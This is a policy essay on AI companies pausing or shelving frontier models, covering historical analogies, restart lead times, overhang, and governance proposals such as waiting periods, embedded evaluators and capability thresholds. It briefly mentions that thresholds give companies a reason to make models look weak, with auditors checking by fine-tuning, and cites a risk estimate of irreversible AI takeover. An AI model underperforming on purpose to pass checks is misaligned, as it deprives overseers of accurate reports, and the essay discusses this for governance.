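He Jiankui had done what other laboratories were refraining from, and most of them responded by defending that restraint. In March 2019, a group of 18 scientists and ethicists, including pioneers of the editing technique, called for an international moratorium on creating gene-edited children. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison that December. One exception was Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who said in 2019 that he planned to edit embryos for implantation. The Russian health ministry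 called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead.

A rival's release can strengthen a developer's decision to hold back a capability if the release looks like a failure. He Jiankui proved that a scientist could produce gene-edited children, but he also showed other scientists that doing so could destroy a career. Those scientists lost no customers by waiting, and many countries prohibited the procedure. Since 2015, the US Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of it.

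In 2025 two American startups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to research embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it wanted to find out whether the technique could be made safe before anyone used it. Neither company had announced a pregnancy by the end of that year. He Jiankui's announcement probably did not prompt them, because it came nearly seven years earlier. More accurate editing methods and willing investors are more likely explanations. If one of these companies now starts a pregnancy without a scandal, the other will be under much more pressure to follow than He's rivals were in 2018, because its investors will expect a return.

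By contrast, scientists began two research pauses in order to agree on rules, and the end of each pause depended on having them. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety principles in February 1975, and official American guidelines followed in 1976. In January 2012 researchers paused experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus more transmissible. They planned to wait 60 days but waited a year, until several countries had settled the conditions for the work, and those in the United States were told to wait for their government's rules. Research funders could also enforce the rules in both cases by refusing money to anyone who ignored them, so a laboratory gained little by restarting first.

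### Which cases enter the record

These examples are known because Britain used gas, the United States built new weapons, and He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. A government or company that quietly drops an idea after a rival has gone ahead leaves much less evidence for historians.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues that people are too pessimistic about restraint because they remember new weapons and failed treaties better than weapons that nobody built. When they do notice an abandoned technology, they may assume it would never have worked. Maas lists many abandoned projects, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered. In an online comment, he says his longer list has about 160 candidates, many of which he had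 yet to examine properly.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a rival releases something an organisation is holding back in 100 cases, and the organisation restarts its own work in 30 of them. If historians record 90 per cent of the restarts but only 20 per cent of the continued holds, they will know of 27 restarts and 14 continued holds. Restarts will seem to follow a rival's release about two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

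Lists of restraint have the opposite bias. A researcher who looks for abandoned technologies will find them, so 160 examples are little evidence of how often restraint succeeds unless someone also counts the failures. Many of the examples also do not involve a rival that had already gone ahead. The Soviet Union's abandoned early computer network and the reluctance to build sawmills in England show that people sometimes leave useful technologies alone, but not whether they would continue to do so after a competitor succeeded.

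The reasons for stopping also matter, because dropping a technology that was simply worse than the alternative is not restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers' preference for petrol engines, which they saw as more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time seem at least as good an explanation.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to address this problem with a strict definition. It looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. Ending the American biological weapons programme is a doubtful case by this standard, because Nixon's advisers did not think he was giving up much. Most of the laboratories that declined to follow He Jiankui also had little to gain and a good deal to lose. OpenAI's restrictions on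 Voice Engine come closer to meeting the definition, since the company kept them while competitors were selling voice cloning.

The strict definition therefore excludes some of the more encouraging examples. It leaves open how often organisations forgo a technology they badly want after a rival has it. A company holding back its best AI model would be in this situation once a competitor released a similar one.

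### How far the comparison with weapons goes

Deterrence is a weaker argument for resuming shelved AI capabilities than for restarting a weapons programme. Britain in 1915 and Reagan in the 1980s argued that they needed chemical weapons to retaliate, but a company's own model does not deter criminals from misusing a competitor's.

Commercial pressure is much stronger in AI than it was in chemical weapons. The American government earned nothing from its chemical weapons and lost no customers while Congress debated them. AI companies need revenue from new models to pay for the next ones. Maas also notes that some past technologies were easier to abandon because they had a long, uncertain path to completion with no profitable steps along the way, or because a single institution controlled the work. AI companies can sell each intermediate model, and no single institution controls the field.

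Copying an AI model also costs far less than producing more chemical weapons. A country that decided to produce chemical weapons had to make, fill and store every shell, so stopping production limited its stockpile. A company with finished weights can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, without manufacturing anything. In 1990 the American and Soviet presidents could agree to destroy stockpiles and send inspectors to check, but no agreement could recover weights that a rival had published.

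These differences leave politicians less time to intervene. Between Reagan's first certification and the first new weapon, Congress voted several times, a commission reported and the NATO allies gave their views. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 lasted 11 days. A legislature that takes years to authorise a restart can hardly supervise companies whose competitors release comparable models every few months.

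Gene editing is a closer match in one respect, because private companies with investors are now pursuing it. But a company using the technique needs a clinic, a patient and a pregnancy, and the result is a child whom doctors can examine. Regulators can intervene at several points and have at least nine months to act after the process begins. A company that resumes using a shelved model internally needs no outside help and may leave no sign visible to outsiders.

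## How long a restart takes

A company that has shelved a finished model may be able to release it within weeks of deciding to, while one that never trained the model may need most of a year. This lead time also affects how a company behaves during a hold. A company that can restart in two months can wait to see whether a rival's release does any harm, but one that needs ten months may start before it knows, for fear of falling too far behind.

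### The parts of a restart

Some parts of a restart have to follow one another, while others can happen at the same time:

T = decision + remaining training + max(safeguards and testing, computing capacity, staff) + rollout

T is the lead time, and max means the longest of the three tasks in brackets. Separate teams can do those tasks in parallel, so only the longest affects the total.

The decision runs from the first choice to restart until everyone who must approve it has done so. Remaining training is the pretraining and reinforcement learning the developer has not finished, including any wait for the chips and people to do it. Safeguards and testing are what the developer wants in place before people use the model. Computing capacity and staff are the computers that will run the model for users and the employees who will support them. Rollout is the time it takes to extend access to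 everyone meant to have it.

A developer that kept the finished weights has no training left to do, so it doesn't need a training cluster or a team to run one. A developer that stopped partway needs to complete only the rest of the training run. In either case, the developer still has to do safeguards work and testing. Old test results may be out of date if attackers have learned new techniques or if the model will now work with new tools.

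How long a restart takes depends heavily on how much of the work was done before the company shelved it. In one invented example, a company has a finished model and has held back only its release. In another, a company never began pretraining, so it needs 4 weeks to free chips and assemble a team, 18 weeks for pretraining, and 12 weeks for reinforcement learning and other post-training.

| Part (weeks) | Finished model | Pretraining never began |
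|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 | 3 |
| Remaining training | 0 | 34 |
| Safeguards and testing | 6 | 6 |
| Computing capacity for users | 1 | 1 |
| Support staff | 1 | 1 |
| Rollout | 1 | 1 |
| **Lead time** | **8** | **44** |
| **Lead time without safeguards and testing** | **3** | **39** |

Skipping safeguards and testing saves both companies five weeks, which cuts the first company's lead time by more than 60 per cent and the second's by about 11 per cent. The second might save no time, because it could prepare its safeguards during the eight months of training. A competitor clause that loosens safeguards therefore most benefits a company with a finished model, which can also act on it fastest.

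The order of the parts changes for models at OpenAI's Critical level, which need safeguards even during development. A developer would need some of these safeguards in place before it could resume training such a model. All the time spent putting those in place would add to the lead time, so skipping them would save more time than in the second example.

### How far apart developers are

Measured gaps between developers suggest how long a company can hold back a capability before others have it too. They don't measure how long the capability takes to develop, because a follower has usually started work well before the leader's release.

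Data from the research organisation Epoch AI allow a rough check of Amodei's claim that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score for general capability. Google passed 153 points with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. OpenAI passed that score 23 days after Google, and Anthropic 79 days after Google. OpenAI and Anthropic both passed 155 points on 5 February 2026, followed by Google two weeks later and Meta on 8 April.

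These dates are consistent with Amodei's account, although the scores are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 155.3, with a range from 152.4 to 163.1, so a lead of a few weeks may not be meaningful. Release dates also don't include the time a model spends inside a company, which was more than three months for Mythos.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates, mainly from Epoch AI's measurements, that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones. It suggests adding about two months because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models.

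That longer estimate starts from the work of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which calculated that the leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, and that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers seem to make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of other developers' models.

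Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on what the tests measure. On the general index, Epoch AI once put the average lag at three months, and it puts the lag since January 2026 at four. The average difference in score was 8 points. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so a lag of four months may make open models look closer than they are.

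The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyberattacks, which worried developers most in 2026. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker because it comes from fewer tests.

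Other estimates are similar. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a general gap of four to eight months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities for GLM-5.3, a newer model. But AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match the unusually large jumps of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5.

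Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the much-discussed open model of January 2025, for economically valuable work. A company that holds back a model today may therefore lose customers to open models, even if those models trail on benchmarks by as many months as before.

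A developer that holds back a model only to prevent public misuse can expect this reason to weaken after roughly half a year, when people may be able to download a comparable model. AISI regards those months as time for defenders who already have access to the best closed models to prepare. A developer mostly wastes that time unless it gives defenders limited access to its model during the hold.

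### How long others took to match GPT-3

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, examines a case where followers had to build most of the capability themselves. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after that paper, and Meta completed the first successful deliberate copy, OPT-175B, 23 months after it.

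DeepMind was faster because it already had the engineers, data and computers. Cottier thinks it and Google mainly lacked knowledge of how useful such a model would be and how predictably language models improve with size. They learned both from OpenAI's paper. Developers without such resources had more trouble getting computing power and, after that, people with the right experience. EleutherAI, an independent research group, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time of the study. Meta's 23 months include any time before it decided to try, so they are an upper limit on its lead time.

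Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed its paper by four months and DeepMind delayed its own by nine, partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He thinks both delays slowed other developers but did not estimate by how much. He estimates that if OpenAI had never published GPT-3 or the research behind it, another developer would have discovered a comparable model or the underlying principle after about six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

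Seven months is still a useful figure for a leading company that never trained a capability and restarts work on it after seeing a rival succeed. Training runs are much larger today, but so are the companies' computing clusters. Seven months is about 30 weeks, close to the 34 weeks of training in the second invented example. That example's total of 44 weeks also includes the decision, safeguards, testing and release.

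### What changes during a hold

A restart can become quicker while a company waits. Cottier puts the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million and that of Meta's OPT-175B, two years later, at $1.7 million. Meta used chips up to six times as efficient and could draw on published methods and free software. It also needed a core team of only 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. A company that had planned GPT-3 in 2020 and shelved it before training would have found the same project far cheaper in 2022.

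But that company would probably not have wanted the same model by then. Its rivals would have released better models, so it would have used much of the saving to train a larger one. Better chips and algorithms shorten the time needed to reach a fixed level of ability more than the time needed to catch up with rivals.

A rival's release can also speed up a restart more directly. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. These developers can train on the leader's outputs, copy proven methods, and buy training data and practice environments cheaply a few months after the leader paid full price. An American company that has held back can do some of this too, but it must either do without a competitor's outputs or break that competitor's terms of use to train on them.

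Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users to make the models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures against copying have cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning helps less in coding, because customers can still see which files a model edits and which tests it runs.

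AI can also write research code during a hold. METR's researchers attributed much of Anthropic's recent doubling in speed to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If AI halved the time for safeguards and testing in the invented examples, each company would save three weeks. The first could then release its model after five weeks instead of eight, while the second would still need 41 weeks. The length of a long training run depends mainly on how many chips a company has, so AI shortens it only by finding more efficient methods.

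Other changes make a restart slower. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If those employees are in the middle of security work when training is due to begin, the company has to either wait or leave the work unfinished. Some may also prefer to stay on their new projects.

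Deleting data can lengthen a restart even more. Facebook deleted more than a billion faceprints in 2021. It kept its engineers and probably could have rewritten the software quickly, but to identify people again it would have had to reprocess their photographs. Similarly, a developer that deleted a model's weights would have to repeat the training.

Computers that a company has assigned to other work are easier to recover. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that AI companies spend on making models more capable. In its sample figures, this share falls from 64 to 19 per cent, and the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. A company could technically move the chips back within days, but it might have signed contracts with those customers, and it would lose the revenue from them.

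A shelved model can also become outdated. OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in November 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by December, judging by Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, which calls it the latest frontier model. When a newer model replaces a shelved one, the lead time that matters is the newer model's.

### Does a pause store up progress?

A common objection to pausing AI training is that the delayed progress arrives all at once when training resumes. During a pause, chips keep improving and researchers keep finding better methods, so the first model trained afterwards may be much more capable than the last one before it. People would have had no intermediate models to learn from. AI researchers often call such unused potential an overhang.

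Suppose a pause lasts P months, and a fraction f of normal progress continues during it. When training resumes, the developer can make a jump worth f × P months of progress, but it remains (1 − f) × P months behind where it would have been without the pause. After a 12-month pause with f at one half, the jump and the remaining delay are both six months. If f were close to 1, the pause would lead to a large jump and almost no lasting delay, while if f were close to zero, there would be almost no jump.

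The objection therefore depends on how much progress continues without new training runs, and some clearly does. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the month it had originally planned to begin pretraining its next model. But developers also learn by training and using new models, and revenue from those models pays for more chips. ChinaTalk adds that if American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. A delay by the leaders would then also slow the followers, and f would be well below 1.

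Extra computing power also produces a smaller jump than its size suggests, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. If Larsen and Dean's sample company returned from 19 to 64 per cent, it would have 3.4 times as much computing power for capabilities research. The Institute for Progress treats a 16-fold difference in computing power as worth 13 months. On the same logarithmic scale, 3.4 times is worth 13 × ln 3.4 / ln 16, or just under six months. This estimate is rough because the institute was comparing countries with a lasting difference in computing power.

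A developer can use what it has stored up in stages. OpenAI did smaller reinforcement learning runs before its largest one in August 2026, and in 2019 it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. A company under pressure to catch up is less willing to take intermediate steps, so a gradual restart is more plausible when its rivals have paused too. If they have not, the company's jump matters less to the public, which has already seen the rivals' intermediate models.

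The weapons cases partly support both sides. Soviet designers kept working during the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, and their government exploded the largest bomb in history within two months of resuming tests. American scientists worked on the hydrogen bomb at low priority for seven years without finding a workable design. Background work built up progress when the basic method was known and only the tests were missing. Current AI training is more like the Soviet case, because developers know that larger runs with better methods usually produce better models.

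The objection applies more to holds on release than to holds on training. If Anthropic withholds new models from general release but keeps improving them internally, its customers and the people who defend against misuse may eventually face several improvements at once. Giving defenders early access reduces that problem, as it did with Mythos.

Some supporters of a slowdown worry more about a pause that is too short than about the jump after it. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that very low risk would require many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably not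 enough and would use it to set up more lasting rules. The overhang is a problem for this plan only if the year ends without such rules and companies return to full speed.

### Lead times in past cases

The time between a rival's release and a restart is longer than the true lead time if the organisation hesitated before deciding, and shorter if it had already started to prepare. AI companies seldom say when they made the decision, so most of their lead times have only an upper limit. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, but Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule.

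The time between a competitor's release and a company's own launch can be a misleading measure of how long a restart takes. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed the first version by roughly six months. If he was counting back from the launch, the model was ready in about September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Anthropic needed none of the 104 days for basic training.

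Governments left better records of their decisions than companies did. Their shortest lead times, 10 days in 1961 and at most 17 in 1998, are comparable to those of a company with finished weights. Like such a company, the governments had done most of the work beforehand. The table leaves out capabilities that have stayed on hold.

| Restart | Time since rival's release | Lead time | What took the time |
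|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Just over two months | Unknown, as OpenAI's plan was older than the rival's release | Staged release and partners' research |
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | About five weeks | Unknown | Rollout to the remaining users |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | 111 days to public access | At most 111 days, if Google decided after ChatGPT's launch | Product work and six weeks with selected testers |
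| Claude, 2023 | 104 days | At most 104 days, if Anthropic decided after ChatGPT's launch | Trials with partners |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | 47 days after GPT-5.5 | 63 days from the announced plan | Safeguards against cyberattacks |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | No known rival trigger | At most 11 days | Repairs to research systems |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No known rival trigger | Unknown, with GPT-6.2 available by December | Work to meet safety standards |
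| British poison gas, 1915 | 156 days | 130 days from Kitchener's statement | Producing gas and training troops |
| American hydrogen bomb, 1952 | 38 months after the first Soviet atomic bomb | 33 months from Truman's statement | Finding a workable design |
| American underground test, 1961 | 14 days | 10 days from Kennedy's order | Final preparations at an existing site |
| American atmospheric tests, 1962 | Nearly eight months | 54 days from Kennedy's announcement, after months of preparation | Political approval, ships, aircraft and instruments |
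| American chemical weapons, 1987 | No single Soviet trigger | Almost six years from Reagan's certification | Votes in Congress and new production lines |
| Pakistan's nuclear tests, 1998 | 17 days | At most 17 days, if Pakistan decided after India's first test | Moving devices and instruments into place |
| American ground-launched missile, 2019 | At least 20 months | About 20 months from the announcement of research | Research and waiting for the treaty to end |

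## Ways to make a hold last

A company that has already trained a model can end a hold on it within weeks, so any arrangement to preserve the hold has to exist before a rival's release. Most proposals take part of the decision away from the company and tie it to published evidence, set dates, outside evaluators, an agreement with rivals, or the law.

### Safety cases

OpenAI already requires a safety case before a model moves to its next stage. This requirement would protect a hold better if OpenAI had to publish the case before restarting and could not cite a rival's release in support. Under this rule, before its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026, OpenAI would have had to name a standard on 18 August and show on 28 August that its smaller runs had met it. It might have started the run on the same day, but outsiders could have judged whether the evidence justified starting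 then.

OpenAI would still be judging its own case. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests giving several outside assessors the same access as employees. Each would estimate the risk a company will create over a coming period, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a legal limit. In the group's example, the limit for each of three companies is roughly a 1 per cent risk per month of an irreversible AI takeover. Over 18 months, their combined risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent, compared with the 75 per cent the group assumes for a race at full speed. The group admits that this limit is enormously high, since American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It also expects companies to press the assessors for lower estimates.

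Safety conditions are also new, and companies expect to rewrite them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares companies' commitments to an early version of a product, which a company tries out and improves. He thinks critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks. Revising often is a sensible way to improve rules that nobody yet knows how to write, but a company under pressure can describe a weaker condition as an improvement. It could avoid suspicion of doing this by applying looser conditions only to future holds and keeping the original conditions for existing ones.

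### Waiting periods

A waiting period avoids arguments about how safe a model is. Under a rule Anthropic announced in November 2026, the company must wait 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier in research on more capable models. Safety work is exempt. Its CEO, Amodei, wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from accelerating. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

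A rival's launch does not change the length of such a wait. But the wait ends on schedule even if the model is dangerous, unless an agency intervenes. It covers only a model's use in research, so it would not delay a public release. If a wait had begun when Anthropic started using Claude Mythos Preview internally, on 24 February 2026, the 14-day rule would have kept the model out of capabilities research until 10 March, and a 60-day rule until 25 April. Neither rule would have changed the date of the general release, 9 June.

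The wait would also slow AI progress less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, even though the wait applied to each new frontier model. Researchers lose little because they can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei in September as hoping that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". By Gould and Bostock's estimate, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year.

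The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait: companies could use a model for AI research only if it was trained at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. The rule would also do little to hold companies back if AI turned out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt that speedup have less reason to object.

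Any exemption for safety work creates a loophole. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety research and capabilities research. As a remedy, a related proposal from the AI Futures Project would reserve some computing power for safety research and require companies to publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used this reserve to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them.

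An auditor could verify when a waiting period began without having a copy of the model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a hash of each version it wants to use. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, so even a small change to them produces a different hash. The company would have to wait a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, before using that version for anything beyond safety testing. It could keep training during the wait. The post rejects a ban on this training because companies would submit fewer versions for testing and unused improvements would build up.

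The hash shows that a version existed on a certain date, but not that employees left it alone afterwards. To check that, the auditor would need records of how the company used its computers.

Another objection to waiting periods is that defenders may need the new model at once. The proposal lets the auditor release one named version early in an emergency, solely to respond to a particular incident. A second body must then confirm or revoke the decision. An early release would help after an attack has begun, but it would not give defenders the months of preparation that Anthropic's partners had with Mythos. Amodei's wait would interfere less with such preparation because it restricts only research on future frontier models.

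### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated training, security and release practices, and would report incidents. Diario TI compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and according to Alberto, Altman said OpenAI would also admit them.

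When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, outside reviewers had not verified its repairs, and the public learned of the restart 22 days later. Such evaluators, working inside OpenAI, could have tested the repairs before the restart and announced it the same day.

Evaluators could also tell rivals whether a hold is real. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published on 30 November, OpenAI complains that it increasingly has to make safety decisions without knowing whether competitors follow comparable standards. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, six months of secrecy gave a company a three-month lead. If evaluators reported a restart within two weeks, the hidden lead would shrink to about one week. They would have to reveal only whether the company was training a frontier model, not any technical secrets.

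But an evaluator who sees a company break its promise may only be able to report it, and may hesitate to do even that if the company chooses its evaluators and can end their access. The FRONTIER Act, a bill published in July 2026 by the American congresswoman Lori Trahan, would have the government license independent verification organisations, as defined in the text from Rep. Trahan's office. According to the summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether these organisations remain independent of the AI industry.

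### Shared capability thresholds

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in the November essay that AI companies agree on a series of capability thresholds. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before developing a model beyond each one. They also want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and this limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind.

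OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. If a model always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

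Perplexity misses much of what now makes models dangerous. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at cyberattacks. OpenAI also proposes using other tests, and judging the first set of safeguards by whether people can still monitor what the models do.

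A threshold also gives companies a reason to make their models look weak. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by briefly training a model on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

Diario TI notes that the essay does not say where the first threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The last omission matters most when a rival breaks the agreement. If the agreement then lapsed for everyone, it would work like a competitor clause, and the least careful company would again decide when everyone releases. If the others remained bound, they would lose customers to that rival unless some authority could stop it.

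Amodei would give that authority to a government agency, which would set the thresholds and could block the training or release of a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. He does not propose figures for the thresholds either. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a training run while Google released Gemini 4 Neon. A common threshold would have applied to both companies, but it would have stopped Google only if its models had reached it without the required safeguards.

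### What the law requires

A law can bind all the competing developers in a country, whether or not they agree to it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reports that three American states have passed laws on safety frameworks for frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice passed.

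| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Could it stop a restart? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force | Only if the restart would break the company's own published framework |
| New York and Illinois laws | Passed, with New York's taking effect in January 2027 | Little sign of it, as they also centre on companies' frameworks |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Partly, as the European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model from the European market |
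| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | Yes, by temporary order |
| Amodei's principles | Proposed | Yes, as regulators could block training, internal use or release |
| Bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Proposed in Congress | Yes, permanently, for "superintelligent" AI |

The state laws mostly make a restart public. California's law was already in force when Anthropic replaced its pause pledge in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with what a leading company could lose by waiting. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had proposed federal penalties that would be tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Much also depends on enforcement, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California applies its law will influence AI governance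 well beyond the state.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with the possibility of renewal. If the secretary had issued a provisional order on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, it could have lasted until 4 September, a week after OpenAI started its largest reinforcement learning run. But the secretary might not have considered a break-in at one company evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk.

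The US government has already imposed a hold without a law designed for AI. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Trump administration used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from the model. LawAI, a legal research group, explains that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Anthropic could not have ended the order by pointing to a competitor. But the order applied to only one company's model, so it did not stop rivals from gaining customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the administration now regularly prevents releases under unspecified criteria, so a company cannot know in advance what would satisfy it.

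This experience supports one of the main objections to regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about the officials who could switch it off. He also argues that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei partly addresses this by limiting his proposed law to frontier companies, which would exempt small developers. He would also keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules, and let states pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

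These limits do not stop large companies from shaping the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a framework OpenAI published in June described the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements or assessors. A startup that reached the frontier would then face rules that its established competitors had helped write. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger of arbitrary decisions, but an appeal takes time, and a rival could gain customers in the meantime.

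Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar as saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build such AI first and because people would lose its benefits. A permanent ban would suit a danger that no safeguard can remove, but banning a capability that defenders also need, such as finding software flaws, would give up more than a conditional hold would.

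The most common objection is that American law does not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn from American models. The group would also let the United States relax its limits if China sped up. Amodei would combine the law with export controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

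These replies are stronger for new capabilities than for ones Chinese companies already have. A law that held back an American model for a year would probably not keep similar hacking abilities from the public, because open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by much less than a year. The law would still prevent accidents in the American company's own training, because those accidents do not depend on what Chinese developers have released.

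### Agreements between companies and between states

AI companies could also agree to hold back together. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, reprinted in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked only for help developing the tools for this, not for companies to hold back yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. One count found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, but xAI employees were absent. An agreement without xAI would leave at least one American company free to move first.

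Some earlier promises depended on everyone joining. Tech Trenches describes a June pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same, and says the company would never have to keep it because at least one rival would always refuse. A conditional pledge can still help if there is a workable way for it to take effect. Companies could, for instance, deposit signed commitments that take effect once enough of them have joined and evaluators have confirmed that each company can detect a violation.

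Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei sees steps in it similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord has no legal force, so a company could leave or ignore it when a rival released a new model. Its auditors could disclose a breach, which might matter to customers and investors.

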